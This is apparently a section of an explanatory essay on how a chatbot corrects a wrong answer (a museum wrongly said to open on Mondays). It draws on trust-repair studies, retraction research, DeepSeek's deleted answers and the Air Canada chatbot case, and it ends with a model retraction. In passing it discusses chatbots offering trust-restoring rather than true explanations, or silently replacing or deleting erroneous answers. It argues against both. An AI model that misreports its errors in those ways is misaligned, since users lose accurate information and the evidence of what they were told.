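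A larger experiment suggests that the result depends on how human the system seems. In *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust?*, Kim and Song (2021) had 193 people make 40 investment choices with advice from an artificial agent that made mistakes. A humanlike agent regained more trust by blaming itself, whereas a machinelike one regained more by blaming outside causes. Chatbots talk like people but often present themselves as software, so it isn't obvious which result applies to them. Either way, a chatbot should give the true explanation, not choose one because it restores trust. If the museum's website was out of date, the chatbot should say so, and if it never checked the website, it should say that.

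Repeated apologies work less well. In *Three Strikes and you are out!*, Esterwood and Robert (2023) had 240 people work with a robot that made several mistakes. After each one, the robot apologized, denied the mistake, explained it or promised to do better. None of these responses fully restored people's view of the robot as trustworthy after repeated mistakes, and denial was the least effective. This may be reasonable, since a robot that keeps making the same mistake deserves less trust even if it politely admits it each time.

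The closest evidence on unacknowledged corrections concerns contradictions within a single reply. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer factual questions with the help of a language model's replies. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself or the reply gave sources.

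So some people do notice a contradiction and become more careful, which slightly favors silently replacing an error over leaving it in place. But in that experiment the conflicting statements were in the same reply. The museum user would have to compare two messages seven turns apart, and would probably be more likely to miss the conflict.

These experiments mostly measured preference, trust or reliance. A test closer to the museum case would give people a plan based on a wrong answer, correct the answer either openly or silently, and count how many still follow the plan. This outcome matters more to users than how likeable the chatbot seems.

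### Where the correction appears

A chatbot can say that it withdraws an earlier answer, and the app can also show this by marking or removing the original message.

| Display | What alerts the user | Does it identify the withdrawn claim? | What the user finds on scrolling back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction in a later turn | The new message | Yes, if the message names the claim | The old answer, unmarked |
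| Mark on the original message | The mark, if the user sees it | Yes, if it marks the exact words | The old answer, with a warning |
| Deleted message | A gap or a standard notice | Usually not | Nothing, or the notice |

A correction in a later turn reaches users where they are already reading, but someone who reopens the chat later to check a detail may find only the first answer. Scientific publishing has a similar problem. In *Continued post-retraction citation of a fraudulent clinical trial report*, Schneider, Ye and colleagues (2020) tracked citations of a paper that its journal had retracted for falsified data. Of the 112 later publications whose citations they could examine, 107 didn't mention the retraction. The researchers partly blame the way digital libraries display retracted papers.

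A mark on the original message solves this problem, but the user may not scroll back far enough to see it before leaving for the station. On Wikipedia's discussion pages, an editor who changes a comment after someone has replied should normally strike through the old words and leave them readable, so that the reply still makes sense. A chatbot app could strike through "open on Mondays" in the same way and link it to the correction.

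The mark also has to reach the model. If the app crosses out the old answer on the screen but sends the model the original text, the developer would need to add a note to that text saying the claim was withdrawn.

Deleting a message is the worst way to correct a factual error, because users aren't told which claim to stop believing. Even a clear correction may not end a false claim's influence. In January 2025, users of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek watched it write answers on politically sensitive subjects, which the app then replaced with a notice that the topic was beyond its scope. Users could tell from the notice that something had been removed, but not whether any of it was false.

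Deletion also removes the user's evidence. Jake Moffatt could show the tribunal a screenshot of what Air Canada's chatbot had said about bereavement fares. If the answer had been deleted before Moffatt saved it, the airline could more easily have denied it. An app may have good reasons to remove some text, such as someone's home address or instructions for a weapon, but it can still leave a notice saying what it removed and why.

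When a chatbot has given the wrong opening hours, it is best to display a correction in the next message, so that the user notices, and to mark the old message, so that it doesn't mislead anyone who returns to it. If the developer can provide only one, it should be the correction, because the user may be about to buy a ticket.

### A retraction for the museum user

In its last reply, the chatbot needs to name the old claim and withdraw it before proposing a new day. It should then give a true reason for the mistake. A chatbot that doesn't know why it made a mistake should say so. Finally, it should go through the plans that depended on the claim and leave the others alone.

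In the following version, the chatbot gave its first answer without looking anything up and has since checked the museum's website. The user has mentioned a train arriving at 11:30 and a lunch reservation near the museum.

> I take back what I told you earlier about the museum being open on Mondays. It is closed on Mondays. I hadn't checked the hours, and the museum's website lists it as open from Tuesday to Sunday, so the Monday plan won't work. If you haven't bought your train ticket, I suggest going on Tuesday. If you have, I suggest finding out whether you can exchange it before you change anything else. You would also need to move your lunch reservation and check that a Tuesday train arrives around 11:30. What we said about luggage still applies.
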